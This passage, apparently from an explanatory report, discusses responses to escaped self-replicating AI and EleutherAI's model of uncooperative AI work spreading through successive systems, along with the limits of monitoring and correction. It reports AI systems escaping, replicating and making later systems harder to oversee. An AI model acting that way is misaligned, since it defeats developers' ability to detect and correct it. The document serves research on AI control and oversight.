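In the calculations above, digital vermin would lower the copying rate by leaving the rogue AI fewer suitable machines, while hunter/killer AI would speed up removal. Hunter/killer AI would also spread by itself, so its capacity could grow with the outbreak instead of staying at 100 removals a day. That is a large advantage, but it requires releasing a second self-replicating AI. Vermeer warns that a tool free enough to defeat the rogue AI might be impossible for humans to control, and that restrictions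 meant to keep it safe might make it too weak.

Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to work reliably, even in combination, so preventing such a crisis is essential. His conclusion does not apply directly to a few recently escaped copies, because he assumes the copies have already spread. He expects local measures to do less damage when defenders know where the copies are. He also recommends that governments and companies plan together before a crisis, so that many can act quickly at the same time. In the calculations, this would shorten the delay before the response starts and raise the number of copies that defenders can remove.

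### A model of monitoring and correction

The research group EleutherAI has modelled a related race between misbehaving AI and the people trying to correct it. The model covers AI systems that help build new ones inside development companies, not escaped copies. Some of these systems' work, which EleutherAI calls uncooperative, may make later systems harder to oversee. Uncooperative work leads to more of the same, and cooperative work also produces some by accident. Developers can suppress misbehaviour only after observing and fixing the problem behind it.

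Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, the uncooperative share of AI work rises from 5% to about 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. Monitoring about three times as much or fixing known problems about six times as fast would keep the share below 10%. But even extremely fast fixing could not bring it below about 8%, because developers cannot fix problems they have not observed.

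In the model, fixing problems faster soon helps less and less. Let ρ be the rate at which developers fix known problems, relative to the growth of AI labour. In the long run, they have fixed a share ρ/(1 + ρ) of known problems. This share is 56% at EleutherAI's central value of ρ = 1.27. Fixing problems six times as fast raises it to 88%, and going faster still can add at most 12 percentage points.

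This is the same kind of limit as for escaped copies, where even instant shutdown leaves a reproduction number of (1 − f)R0. The models' agreement is not independent evidence, because both are built on the assumption that nobody can correct a problem they have not found. The figures of 8%, three times and six times apply only to EleutherAI's model and do not measure how much faster defenders would have to shut down an escaped copy.

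EleutherAI acknowledges that many of its assumptions have only weak evidence behind them, and that slightly different values could lead to either a safe outcome or complete loss of control. The central scenario assumes that all misbehaviour can pass itself on to later systems, which is not true today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. The model also doesn't limit how much misbehaviour developers can correct at once, so it is too optimistic when the uncooperative share is large.

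EleutherAI ran its model under different assumptions, and 35% of the simulated futures ended well. The share was 60% when developers had observed no more misbehaviour than today by the time AI contributed as much to AI development as people do, and 29% when they had observed more. But every simulated future that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly with almost the same observed misbehaviour, so low or falling numbers of detected cases are not enough to show that control is working.

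EleutherAI recommends prioritising measurements of how effectively uncooperative behaviour reproduces, including through autonomous replication. It doubts that a single experiment could do this, because the answer depends on the real environment and on the best strategy the AI systems discover. For escaped copies, the experiments would also have to include defenders. Researchers could measure the response delay, detection fraction and copying rate in a test network where defenders search for copies and shut them down, although the results would still depend on how closely the network and its defenders resembled real ones.
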